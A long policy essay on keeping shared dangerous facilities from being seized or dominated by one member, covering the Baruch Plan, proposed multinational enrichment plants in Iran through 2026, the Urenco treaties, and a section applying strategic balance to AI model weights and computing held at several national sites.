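Suppose four countries, A, B, C and D, each host one identical plant, and nobody has a stock of bomb material. A country that seizes its plant gets its first bomb in month 12, as in Baruch's estimate, and another every month after that. The others notice at once, take a month to decide, and then seize their own plants. The production rate and the one-month delay are invented, so the comparison between cases matters more than the totals.

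| Who seizes first | Their first bomb | The others' first bombs | Bombs in month 12 | Bombs in month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 against 0 | 7 against 18 |
| A and B together | Month 12 | Month 13 | 2 against 0 | 14 against 12 |
| A, B and C together | Month 12 | Month 13 | 3 against 0 | 21 against 6 |
| A alone, with a six-month head start | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 against 0 | 13 against 18 |

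When A acts alone, it has the world's only bomb for one month. In month 13 the others have three bombs to its two, and their lead keeps growing. Even if B is the only country that responds, it stays just one bomb behind A. Strategic balance works well in this case, which is the one the 1946 group had in mind.

Alliances make the result much less reliable. If A and B seize their plants together, they stay slightly ahead of C and D. If D stays out, A and B have 14 bombs in month 18 and C has 6. But if B merely stands aside while A acts alone, C and D still have 12 bombs to A's 7.

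A country that expects to face all the others is in the worst position. Against A, B and C together, D has 6 bombs to their 21. D could demand three plants instead of one, which would match the other three countries combined. But if their alliance later broke up, each would have a neighbour with three times its capacity. With more than two hosts, no distribution is balanced under every possible alliance. Whoever chooses the sites has to guess who will side with whom, and countries that disagree about that will also disagree about which distribution is fair.

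A head start does more damage to the balance. Suppose A has secretly built its bomb workshops and trained its staff, which saves it six months. It is then the only country with bombs from month 6 until month 13, by which time it has seven. If all four kept producing, the other three combined would overtake A in month 16, but A could destroy their plants in month 7, or threaten to do so unless they stopped.

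Making the plants slower to convert would not close this gap. If conversion took 24 months, A would have its first bomb in month 18 and the others in month 25, so A would still be the only country with a bomb for seven months. But the others would have 18 months, instead of 6, to attack A with conventional weapons before it had a bomb. A long conversion time therefore helps mainly by allowing time for a conventional war, and only if somebody is willing and able to fight one.

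### What Baruch changed

Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents, kept most of the March proposals, including an authority that would manage the dangerous plants and spread them around the world. His one major change was on enforcement, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union.

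In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech of 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Baruch asked governments to agree in advance on severe penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, wilfully interfering with the authority's work and seizing one of its plants. He wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council, who could normally veto any punishment, to give up that right for atomic violations. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the American programme, adds that he wanted a simple majority to decide.

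Baruch was trying to fix a real weakness, since the other hosts might hesitate after a seizure. Penalties agreed in advance would leave them less to argue about, and his clause on interference would cover some of the slow takeovers that a rule against seizure might miss. But punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a major war under any voting rule. The March version also didn't need a vote, because each host could respond on its own. The ban on vetoes would therefore probably have added little security, while requiring the Soviet Union to give up its main protection in an organisation where it was usually outnumbered.

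### The Soviet objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, quoted in a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that this reversed the order Baruch wanted, in which a control system had to be working before the United States gave up its bombs.

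Either order required one side to take a large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States was still armed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb programme, which already existed.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the United Nations that October that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March, gave him some grounds for this. It assured American readers that the plants in the United States would stay there throughout the transition, so that a breakdown at any point would leave the country "in a favorable position". Balance would come only at the end, so a Soviet planner had to consider what would happen if the Americans lost interest halfway.

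The Soviet government also feared the authority itself. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the authority's majority might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on that majority's goodwill. On 30 December 1946 the commission had already shown how such votes might go, adopting Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman (1947) called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal, but the Soviet government must have seen it as proof of the danger. A simple majority of the twelve members was seven, so the United States could have lost three of its ten votes and still won.

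The US National Security Council wrote in 1950 that the United States needed an authority that Moscow could not dominate, and that Moscow would regard any country outside its control as at least potentially under American control. If so, no neutral majority was possible. The Soviet Union would be like country D in the four-country example, facing the other three, except that the other three would also vote on where to put the plants.

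Where to put the plants became a dispute in its own right. The plants would generate electricity, so limiting a country's plants also limited its atomic power. The National Security Council expected the Soviet Union to argue that it needed new sources of energy more than the United States did. A distribution chosen for security could leave the Soviet Union short of power, and a hostile majority would decide whether it could have more. The commission's majority favoured national quotas for atomic production. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a draft directive to Soviet delegates in November 1948 stated that quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The talks broke down before anyone had agreed on a list of sites, so nobody knows which distribution the two sides might have accepted.

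The December vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Kihss (1946) reported Gromyko's argument that abolishing the veto would violate the United Nations Charter. Talks continued for more than two years. The Soviet Union eventually offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but still rejected international ownership. The commission reported a deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, shortly after the commission had stopped work.

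### Whether the plan could have succeeded

The Americans were partly to blame. According to Summerscales, Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of working through a United Nations commission with little power. During the talks, French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the discussion from the veto to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans did not help them.

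Nuclear Policy 101 traces the American demands to a mistaken belief that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would always win. The economist Jacob Viner had already disputed this in 1945. He argued that a country that spread out and protected its forces could survive an attack and strike back, and that the prospect of retaliation might deter the attacker. If Viner was right, the United States could have accepted looser terms, because a country that seized plants and built a handful of bombs would have gained less than Baruch feared. His argument also weakens the case for an international authority. Under strategic balance, countries deter each other while each is about a year away from having weapons. If they can deter each other with weapons they already have, they may see little reason to hand their plants to such an authority.

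The evidence from Moscow suggests that better American diplomacy would not have been enough. The Wilson Center notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. As one of the negotiators, Gromyko had reason to present the failure as inevitable, but his account fits the date of the programme.

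One piece of evidence on the other side is that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where he had a veto, and a Soviet scientific adviser had recently complained that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin may simply have wanted a better public position. More flexible American terms might have kept the talks going longer, but probably would not have produced a treaty before the first Soviet test.

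The National Security Council also feared that the Soviet Union might accept a treaty on atomic controls and then attack Western Europe with its conventional forces, after the United States had given up its most important weapon. Matching their atomic plants would not have made the two countries equal, because they differed so much in everything else. Uranium also turned out to be less scarce than the group had thought. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s there was too much of it for control of the mines to be workable. An authority founded in 1947 might have lost control of the raw material within ten years.

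Nobody ever built a system of plants arranged for strategic balance, so none of this refutes the idea. The 1946 talks mainly show how hard it is to set one up when one country has all the plants, its chief rival is secretly building some, and that rival expects to lose every vote.

### When every site holds the whole

The strategic balance proposal was about uranium, which can be divided among countries. Any uranium one country holds is unavailable to the others, so four hosts with equal shares have a quarter each. Model weights can be copied, so if an AI project stores them at four sites, every host has the complete model and only the computers are divided.

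*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) made a similar distinction between the knowledge and the physical facilities behind the American atomic monopoly. It predicted that the knowledge would become general, and planned a balance only for the facilities because knowledge was of limited use without plants. The report suggested that learning all the theory might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, on a programme that would still take many years. Model weights are also information, but a government that already has suitable computers can start using them almost immediately.

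This weakens two of the four premises. Detection becomes much less reliable because someone working for the host can copy the file without disturbing the site. The delay also nearly disappears. A seized enrichment plant has to run for months before it produces enough material for a bomb, but a data centre that already runs the model only needs new instructions.

The premise about matching plants holds better for model weights than for uranium, because every other host already has the same model. In the uranium example, a head start made A the only armed country for seven months. With the weights at all four sites, A can never be the only country with that model unless it destroys or disables the other copies. Spreading the weights therefore protects quite well against one government gaining sole possession, but it also lets each of the four governments do anything the model makes possible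 without asking the others.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how the model could do harm. Some uses become more effective with more computers, such as running thousands of copies to do research or to search for weaknesses in software. If the sites are equal, A can run a quarter of the copies and the other hosts can run three quarters, so they can keep up with A and probably outdo it. Other uses need to succeed only once. If the model could guide a small team through making a dangerous virus, A's quarter of the computers might be more than enough. The other hosts could not undo the release by running more copies, although they might use them to develop a vaccine. They could threaten to retaliate, but only if they could tell who had released the virus.

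Keeping the weights at one site and spreading only the computers would avoid the extra copies. But the host of that site could seize the only copy, which is the danger that spreading was supposed to remove. Encryption could divide the weights among the hosts, if it could withstand a host with physical control of the machines.

For models that don't exist yet, balance works more as it did in 1946. Suppose that the four sites together could train the next model in three months. If the work divided perfectly, A would need 12 months on its own, and the other three together would need four months. A government that seized its site to get ahead would probably lose the race if the others noticed and kept working together. This protection weakens as developers find ways to train with less computing. If an improvement cut the requirement to a quarter, A could train the same model alone in three months.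 The other three could do it in one month, but A might be satisfied with having the model, even if it finished second.

This calculation counts only the project's own computers. The 1946 plan would have banned countries from having dangerous plants of their own, but the members of an AI project might keep large data centres outside it. Suppose each project site has one unit of computing power, A's companies have another five units at home, and B, C and D have one extra unit each. If the project collapses and every government takes over the computers on its soil, A will have six units, as many as the other three combined, even though the project's sites were equal.

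Judging whether a distribution is fair therefore has to involve counting all the suitable computers that each host country could seize. The count should go by location, because a government can send soldiers to a foreign company's data centre as easily as to a domestic one. An American company that builds a data centre abroad adds to the host country's share, unless the company can disable the computers remotely.

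## Seizure by the host country

Without a strategic balance, the partners in a shared plant need other ways to stop its host from taking it over. Researchers and diplomats have worked these out in most detail for Iran, which insists on enriching uranium on its own soil. Iran's opponents fear that it wants the option of building a weapon. Several proposals since 2006 would have let Iran host an enrichment plant if foreign governments jointly owned and ran it with Iran.

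### Plans for a shared plant in Iran

John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, who had worked for the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq, proposed a uranium enrichment plant in Iran that Iran and Western governments would own and operate together, in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006). They gave the terms that September in an article in The Forward, *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*. Iran, France, Germany and the United Kingdom would sign a treaty and become shareholders in a commercial partnership, whose board would hire an international company to run the plant. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium or separate plutonium outside it.

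The plant would start with Iran's own P-1 centrifuges, an inefficient model whose design came from the Khan network. Over seven years or more, the partnership would replace them with about 50,000 machines leased from Urenco. Opaque barriers ("black boxes") would enclose the sensitive parts of each model, and only the technology's owner would handle those parts. Non-Iranians would make up most of every shift and hold the key management posts. The plant would sell its fuel on the world market, with Iran as an ordinary customer.

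*A Solution for the US–Iran Nuclear Standoff* (Luers, Pickering and Walsh, 2008) proposed a version that would start much smaller. Iran would keep its existing centrifuges but share their management with at least two other governments, and any new centrifuges would belong to the consortium. The programme would stay at 3,000 to 4,000 P-1 centrifuges until the consortium was running and its members agreed to add more.

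A group at Princeton University was more concerned with what would happen when the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers expired. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2015) noted in *Building on the Iran Deal* that Iran planned to expand its enrichment capacity more than twentyfold after that. The group wanted to use the ten years to turn Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, into a multinational facility. According to Princeton SPIA's *After the Deal* (2015), Iran's neighbours and at least one of the six powers would buy shares in it. All six already knew how to enrich uranium, so their staff could have full access without learning a new route to a bomb, and the staff would remain after the deal's extra inspections ended.

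The group also hoped that a share in Natanz would give Iran's neighbours less reason to build their own plants. Kazakhstan provides some evidence for this. The National Academies Press study reports that the country said it no longer wanted an enrichment plant after it joined a Russian-led centre at Angarsk in Siberia. But Kazakhstan had no plant to give up, and Russia already has nuclear weapons, so there is no risk that it will seize the Angarsk plant to build its first one.

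### Finding a pretext

A host that wants the plant for itself will look for a justification that other governments might accept, or at least argue about, and being attacked gives it a strong one. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. In *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, Slavin describes how Iran then removed the IAEA's inspectors and cameras. A new law suspended inspectors' access until Iran received security guarantees. Slavin saw this both as a defence against further attacks and as a gamble to get better terms from the agency.

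A host country can also use another government's broken promise as a pretext. The 2015 deal turned Fordow, an enrichment site inside a mountain, into a research plant that could not produce nuclear material. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in November 2019 Iran began feeding uranium gas into Fordow's centrifuges again. President Hassan Rouhani blamed Washington, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Starts Injecting Uranium Gas into Centrifuges at Fordow, Alarming France, Russia*.

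Like Baruch in 1946, Luers and colleagues wanted governments to agree on penalties in advance. The UN Security Council would authorise the shared plant in a resolution that triggered penalties automatically if Iran nationalised the plant or left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Russia or China could not veto them later. But in 2025 Iran shut the inspectors out without leaving the treaty, and a host could similarly "suspend" the partnership on safety grounds without nationalising the plant. Penalties also lose their force against a host already under heavy sanctions, because its opponents have little left to take away.

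### Removing the foreign staff

In Thomson and Forden's plant, foreigners would outnumber Iranians on every shift, so Iran could not openly make weapon-grade uranium without sending them home or locking them up. Either step would warn the partner governments within hours. Thomson and Forden expected this to deter Iran, because seizing the plant would mean breaking a treaty, taking property from powerful governments, expelling the inspectors and in effect announcing, before it had a bomb, that it was racing to build one.

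In *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Richard Nephew, a former US deputy special envoy for Iran, and Patrick Clawson (2025) worried that Iran might keep the foreigners instead of expelling them. They wrote that even American inspectors could end up as hostages and human shields. The partner governments would still get their warning, but they would find it much harder to bomb the plant. After its 1979 revolution, Iran held 52 Americans from the US embassy in Tehran hostage for 444 days.

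In a war, the host may be able to seize the plant without removing its partners' staff. Governments evacuate their citizens from countries at war, and few would leave engineers in a building that a foreign air force might attack. The host could then take over the empty plant and truthfully say that its partners had left. This seems a serious weakness in the plan, because war is also when the host has the strongest motive to build a weapon.

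Foreign involvement at Fordow did not prevent Iran from enriching there again in 2019. A week earlier, according to the British research group BICOM, the US government had extended sanctions waivers so that foreign companies could keep helping to make the site less useful for weapons. Fordow is weak evidence about a shared plant, because Iran owned it and the foreign companies had no say over the centrifuges, but Iran was willing to risk losing their help.

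### Running the plant alone

After a seizure, the host has to run the plant without the foreign staff. The black boxes are meant to make this difficult. Iranian staff would have worked next to the Urenco machines without learning how to repair or copy them, a point Thomson repeated in *Open letter to the UK Government* in 2008. He and Forden also wanted self-destruct devices in the machines, which would help only if they worked during a seizure.

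A lack of spare parts could be another obstacle to seizure. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran’s Centrifuge Program*, suggested that no country should both host the plant and manufacture its centrifuges. A host that seized the plant could not then replace machines as they failed. This would matter a great deal to a government that needed decades of fuel for its power stations, but less to one that wanted a few weapons. That government would need the plant for only weeks or months, so a slowly failing plant might be good enough.

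The expertise barrier weakens over time. In March 2008 Luers and colleagues wrote that Iranian engineers had not yet managed to run a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, at full capacity. By May 2014 Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges, a number it had reached without a consortium.

Foreign owners have overestimated this barrier before. In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which belonged mostly to the British government and French investors. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out that September, but Egypt kept the traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits. Britain and France then invaded alongside Israel, but had to withdraw under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. Their failure weakens Thomson and Forden's argument, which relies on the partners being "powerful governments well placed to retaliate".

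A working enrichment plant gives its host only the material for a weapon, and Thomson and Forden stressed that the host would be vulnerable to attack until it had built and tested one. The threat of attack is credible in Iran's case. But the United States and Israel bombed Iran's sites in 2025 without owning any part of them, so joint ownership probably adds little to the threat. It could even weaken the threat if foreign engineers were still at the plant.

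### What legal immunity can do

The host of an international facility usually signs an immunity agreement, promising not to enter the premises without permission, confiscate the organisation's property, or prosecute foreign staff for their official work. Such an agreement is useful while the host still wants the facility to succeed. It keeps out tax officials, local courts and creditors with a claim on the equipment. It also gives the partners specific grounds to protest early violations, such as a police search of an engineer's office, well before any military seizure.

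If the host takes the plant, immunity makes the seizure plainly illegal. The partners can then claim compensation, ask courts abroad to freeze the host's assets, and challenge anyone who buys the fuel. But these remedies come after the seizure and apply mostly outside the host country. Inside it, only the host's own police and soldiers could enforce the agreement.

Immunity also rarely gives a foreigner the right to stay. In 2019 Iran withdrew the credentials of an IAEA inspector after she set off an alarm at the gate of Natanz. According to an AFP report on SpaceWar, Iran said it suspected her of carrying a "suspect product", but did not say what the product was or whether guards had found it. A host could use similar accusations to send away the staff of a shared plant one at a time.

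The hostages at the US embassy in Tehran had some of the strongest immunity in international law. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release them in December 1979, and again in its judgment of May 1980. Iran ignored the court, then freed them in January 1981 under a negotiated settlement that released Iranian money the United States had frozen. The frozen money gave the Americans something to bargain with, which suggests that partners in a shared plant should want the host to keep substantial assets in their countries.

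A case in North Korea is closer to that of a shared plant. In 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build two power reactors there, in return for a freeze on the North's plutonium programme. A 1996 protocol gave KEDO's staff and property legal immunity. The members suspended construction in late 2003, after the United States had accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea demanded compensation and refused to let KEDO remove its equipment. When the last workers left in January 2006, their vehicles and heavy machinery stayed behind.

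North Korea got little of military value from the abandoned site. Under the original deal, KEDO would not deliver the key nuclear components until inspectors had cleared the North's past nuclear activities, which they never did. Only construction equipment and the concrete shells of unfinished buildings remained. Withholding the dangerous parts worked much better than immunity, but the partners in an operating enrichment plant cannot withhold the centrifuges, because the plant needs them to run.

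### A larger plant is a larger prize

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Glaser and colleagues estimated in 2014 that it would take about 1,500 SWU to turn the low-enriched uranium that Iran was then producing into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Dividing a plant's yearly capacity in SWU by 1,500 gives a rough estimate of how many bombs' worth of uranium a host could produce each year from similar material if it seized the plant.

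| Plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | Equivalent in weapons a year |
|---|---|---|
| Luers and colleagues' shared plant at its start | about 2,100–4,000 | 1–3 |
| Iran's operating centrifuges in 2014 | 7,000–10,000 | 5–7 |
| A plant to fuel one large reactor, at Bushehr in Iran | 100,000 | 67 |
| Thomson and Forden's finished plant | about 4 million | about 2,700 |
| Average Urenco plant at the end of 2012 | 4.2 million | about 2,800 |

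The Urenco figure comes from Carnegie Endowment (2013), which put the company's total capacity at 16.9 million SWU across four plants. Thomson and Forden did not give their plant's capacity, but they expected it to fuel 20 Iranian reactors with about half its output left over. If each reactor needs as much enrichment as Bushehr, the plant's capacity would be about 4 million SWU.

All these figures are upper limits. The host could reach them only if it had enough low-enriched uranium to keep the whole plant running, and they leave out the time it would take to convert the plant. How quickly the host could have its first bomb matters more than the total, since no government needs 2,700.

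Breakout time is how long a state needs, after abandoning its commitments, to obtain enough material for one nuclear weapon. Glaser and colleagues put Iran's at about two months before the 2015 deal and about a year under it. The deal lengthened breakout time by limiting the number of centrifuges and the stock of low-enriched uranium. A plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year does 1,500 SWU in less than six days. At a plant that size, almost all the delay would have to come from getting past the foreign staff and the sealed machines and completing the conversion.

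The protections would also have to disable nearly the whole plant. If a host seized Thomson and Forden's finished plant and could run only 1 percent of it because machines were broken and experts were missing, the host would still have an enrichment capacity of 40,000 SWU a year, at least four times what Iran had running in 2014.

The shared plant could be kept so small that it would hardly be worth seizing, but it would then lose its commercial purpose. The plant that Luers and colleagues proposed to start with could supply at most 4 percent of the fuel for the Bushehr reactor. A plant large enough to fuel even that one reactor could make material for dozens of weapons a year.

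In 2014, Glaser and colleagues suggested a partial solution. Iran could make the parts for about 10,000 advanced centrifuges but store them unassembled under IAEA supervision. Inspectors would soon notice if anyone removed the parts, and Iran would then need at least six months to get a thousand centrifuges working. This would preserve a long delay until the fuel was needed, but not after Iran had installed the centrifuges.

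### Compared with a national plant, or with none

A shared plant in a country that would otherwise have no plant clearly adds danger, because it brings in machines and trained workers that the country lacked. Nephew and Clawson also doubted that the Middle East needed one, since its nuclear energy programmes either were too undeveloped to require more fuel or already had suppliers. For such a country, a share in a plant elsewhere would be safer.

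A multinational plant compares more favourably if the host already has a national one. Luers and colleagues thought the best outcome for the United States would be no enrichment in Iran, and the worst a purely national programme aimed at weapons. They considered the worst more likely, because Iran was adding centrifuges and sanctions were not stopping it. They accepted that Iran could cancel a shared programme and expel its partners, but expected it to face serious consequences for doing so. The owner of a national plant has no partners to expel, so it can start breaking its commitments with less warning.

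Nephew and Clawson proposed a stricter rule, under which negotiators deciding how many centrifuges to allow in Iran should assume that Iran will seize all of them, regardless of who runs them at first. This is a sensible rule for setting the size of a plant. It rules out Thomson and Forden's proposal to accept a larger plant in exchange for joint ownership. Joint ownership may still be worthwhile, because a shared plant with 5,000 centrifuges has more witnesses than a national plant of the same size.

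Whether that exchange makes things safer depends on how likely Iran is to attempt a breakout and how likely an attempt is to succeed before anyone can stop it. If the foreign partners halve the first probability but the larger plant doubles the second, the chance of a successful breakout stays the same. Nobody has good estimates of either probability, which is a reason to prefer a small shared plant.

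A host could also get a bomb by building a secret plant elsewhere instead of seizing the shared one. The National Academies Press study noted that foreign staff make a secret plant harder to hide but may also spread the knowledge needed to build it. Luers and colleagues admitted that Iranian technicians would learn from foreign staff, but could not say whether this would be decisive or whether the Iranians would have learned the same things alone.

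The answer probably depends on how much the host already knows. By 2014 Iran was developing several advanced centrifuges of its own, so foreign partners had less to teach it and could still watch its experts. Training would teach much more to a country that had never enriched uranium. Leaked designs also matter more as centrifuges improve, because a secret plant then needs fewer machines. Urenco's most modern machine does about 100 SWU a year, compared with about 1 for the IR-1, Iran's version of the P-1.

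Thomson and Forden also argued in favour of their plan that a government determined to build a bomb would be better off refusing it, so any government that accepted would be less likely to want a weapon. Lewis (2006), in *Best Option in a Bad Situation*, liked the general approach but doubted that Iran would take the deal. If he was right, the plan would mostly attract the countries that caused the least concern.

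Even a host that accepts a multinational plant in good faith may later have a different government. Enrichment plants run for decades, and a revolution overthrew Iran's government five years after it bought a stake in Eurodif. Thomson and Forden conceded that expropriation was "feasible, and cannot be dismissed", though they thought it unlikely. They were judging the Iran of 2006, whose president had recently told the United Nations that he welcomed a joint programme.

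### The consortium proposals of 2025 and 2026

When the idea of multinational enrichment came back in 2025, the main dispute was whether enrichment would happen in Iran. On 18 May Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, said that the United States could not allow "even one percent of an enrichment capability", according to Iran International's *Witkoff, Araghchi clash over enrichment ahead of fifth round of talks* (2025). Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, called this unrealistic. On 31 May American negotiators reportedly offered Iran a regional enrichment consortium.

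Nephew and Clawson explained why such offers had failed before. A consortium can keep enrichment out of Iran by selling Iran a financial stake in a foreign plant, or by giving it another stage of fuel production, such as preparing uranium for plants abroad. Iran resisted any deal that reduced its role or made it a mere financier. Iran could instead host a plant whose technology it was not allowed to see, as the United States does with Urenco's plant in New Mexico. But the United States already has nuclear weapons and has no reason to seize that plant. The United States had also always refused to accept large-scale enrichment in Iran under a consortium.

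The June 2025 war interrupted the talks. When the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to IAEA estimates reported in Okaz's *خلافات حول مصير اليورانيوم.. مفاوضات واشنطن وطهران «محلك سر»* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as a rough measure for one simple weapon, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. The attacks damaged the enrichment plants, so a consortium would now be rebuilding capacity in Iran instead of taking over a working plant. This makes having no plant there a more realistic alternative than it was in 2008.

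In February 2026, during talks in Geneva, Iran prepared a plan that again included a regional consortium. Under the plan, Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join the consortium, while diluting its highly enriched uranium in stages under IAEA inspection. The United States demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over the uranium, and it wanted the terms to be permanent. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment* reports both positions, citing unnamed officials who spoke to American newspapers.

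Later that month the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April, and that month Ali Nikzad, the deputy speaker of Iran's parliament, described a different kind of consortium. In Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026), he claimed that the United States and Saudi Arabia were going to join Iran in diluting 450 kilograms of enriched uranium on Iranian soil, but that the Americans withdrew. This account comes only from the Iranian side. But a consortium for dilution would have an advantage over a shared enrichment plant, because its job would end once the uranium was diluted, leaving less for Iran to seize and no new plant.

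The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but it soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). Iran has tried to control shipping through the strait, and the United States has blockaded Iranian ports.

Talks resumed in late October. i24NEWS reported in *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (2026) on a draft agreement that would have sent Iran's enriched uranium to a third country, with China and Russia as guarantors. On 1 November Iranian negotiators were in Doha for a third day of talks with Qatari mediators. Reuters reported in *Iran, Qatari mediators hold third day of talks to end US-Iran war* (2026) that Trump had promised not to attack before the American elections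 on 3 November but had not ruled out attacking afterwards.

News reports then gave conflicting accounts of the American position. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, relayed a claim by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would let Iran enrich to 3.67 percent on its own territory, the same level as in the 2015 deal. Iran would dilute its more highly enriched uranium, perhaps with help from a third country. Less than two weeks later, the channel's English service reported that Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment at all (Hindustan Times, *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, 2026). Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so one may have been wrong, or the American terms may have changed.

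Iran has been more consistent about the stockpile. On 11 November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Araghchi said that Iran would negotiate over the stockpile and that a fair formula on enrichment was possible, but only as part of a wider agreement with assurances against another attack. He asked what use an agreement would be if the war resumed two months later. Foreign engineers at a shared plant might provide some of that assurance, since an attacker would risk killing them. Iran could therefore welcome the engineers, whom Nephew and Clawson feared it would use as shields.

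In early December 2026 there was no date for new talks between the United States and Iran. Qatar's foreign ministry said on 1 December that contacts with all parties were continuing, according to Xinhua's *Qatar says contacts ongoing with all parties to revive U.S.-Iran negotiations* (2026). Three days later Pakistan, which had hosted a round in April, again offered Islamabad as a venue, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Пакистан готов еще раз предоставить площадку для переговоров США и Ирана*. The same day Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials in Washington to make sure both were giving Iran the same message. Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026) reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said his country was still ready for dialogue, although its opponents had attacked it three times during earlier discussions.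 The terms reported in the autumn cover the stockpile, enrichment level, inspections, frozen money and shipping, but do not mention a jointly owned enrichment plant.

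## Control by the strongest member

Dominance is the capture of a shared facility by its strongest member without force. It can be harder to notice than a seizure because the other partners may keep their shares, board seats and profits, and each step can be a lawful vote, an ordinary contract or a use the founding treaty never mentioned.

Votes are the easiest part of control to calculate. If members vote in proportion to their shares and a decision needs a fraction q of all votes, a member with share s can pass it alone if s ≥ q and block it alone if s > 1 − q. A member with 52 percent can do both under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs another 14.7 percentage points from other members to pass anything, but it can still block everything. A higher threshold therefore stops the strongest member from changing things alone, but it doesn't help partners change an arrangement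 that already suits that member, such as who manages the facility.

Members' shares also do not always reflect their power. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two of them make a majority, so the smallest has as much voting power as the others. Equal shares do not guarantee equal control either. Britain and the Netherlands each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, own the rest. Yet in 2026 the British government called on the company to help with a British military programme.

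### What the Urenco treaties forbid

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. In its first article, quoted in a filing in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, they agreed to support joint companies that would build and run centrifuge plants and use the process "on a commercial basis". According to the Dutch government, a Joint Committee of the three governments oversees safety and the risk that the technology will spread to weapon programmes.

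France joined part of the arrangement through the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005. The treaty covers the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges. Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of ETC.

*United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, examines what the two treaties would allow Britain to do. That depends on who owns the plant and what the uranium is for.

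| What Britain might want | Do the treaties forbid it? | Where partners could still block it |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco's plant at Capenhurst in England makes uranium for bombs | Yes, under Almelo | They can invoke the treaty |
| The same plant makes uranium for submarine reactors | No | Votes inside Urenco |
| A separate British plant makes submarine fuel with ETC centrifuges | No | Votes inside ETC |
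| The separate plant makes uranium for bombs | No | Votes inside ETC |

The gap comes from how the treaties assign their restrictions. Almelo bars the joint companies from making weapon-grade uranium for explosives, and members without nuclear weapons from using the technology for weapons. Neither ban would apply to a plant that Britain owned alone, because Britain has nuclear weapons and the plant would not belong to a joint company. Almelo also bars members from exploiting centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but making fuel for a government's own navy is not commercial use.

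The Treaty of Almelo requires "appropriate safeguards procedures" at Urenco's plants. For Britain, these are the procedures in its voluntary agreement with the IAEA. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concluded that Britain could not remove the Capenhurst plant from the list of inspected sites, but could legally withdraw military material made there from inspection.

The partners have more power over outsiders than over each other. When they supplied centrifuges to the United States, they attached conditions through a separate treaty signed in Washington in 1992. Neither the Almelo committee nor its Cardiff counterpart has explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to them.

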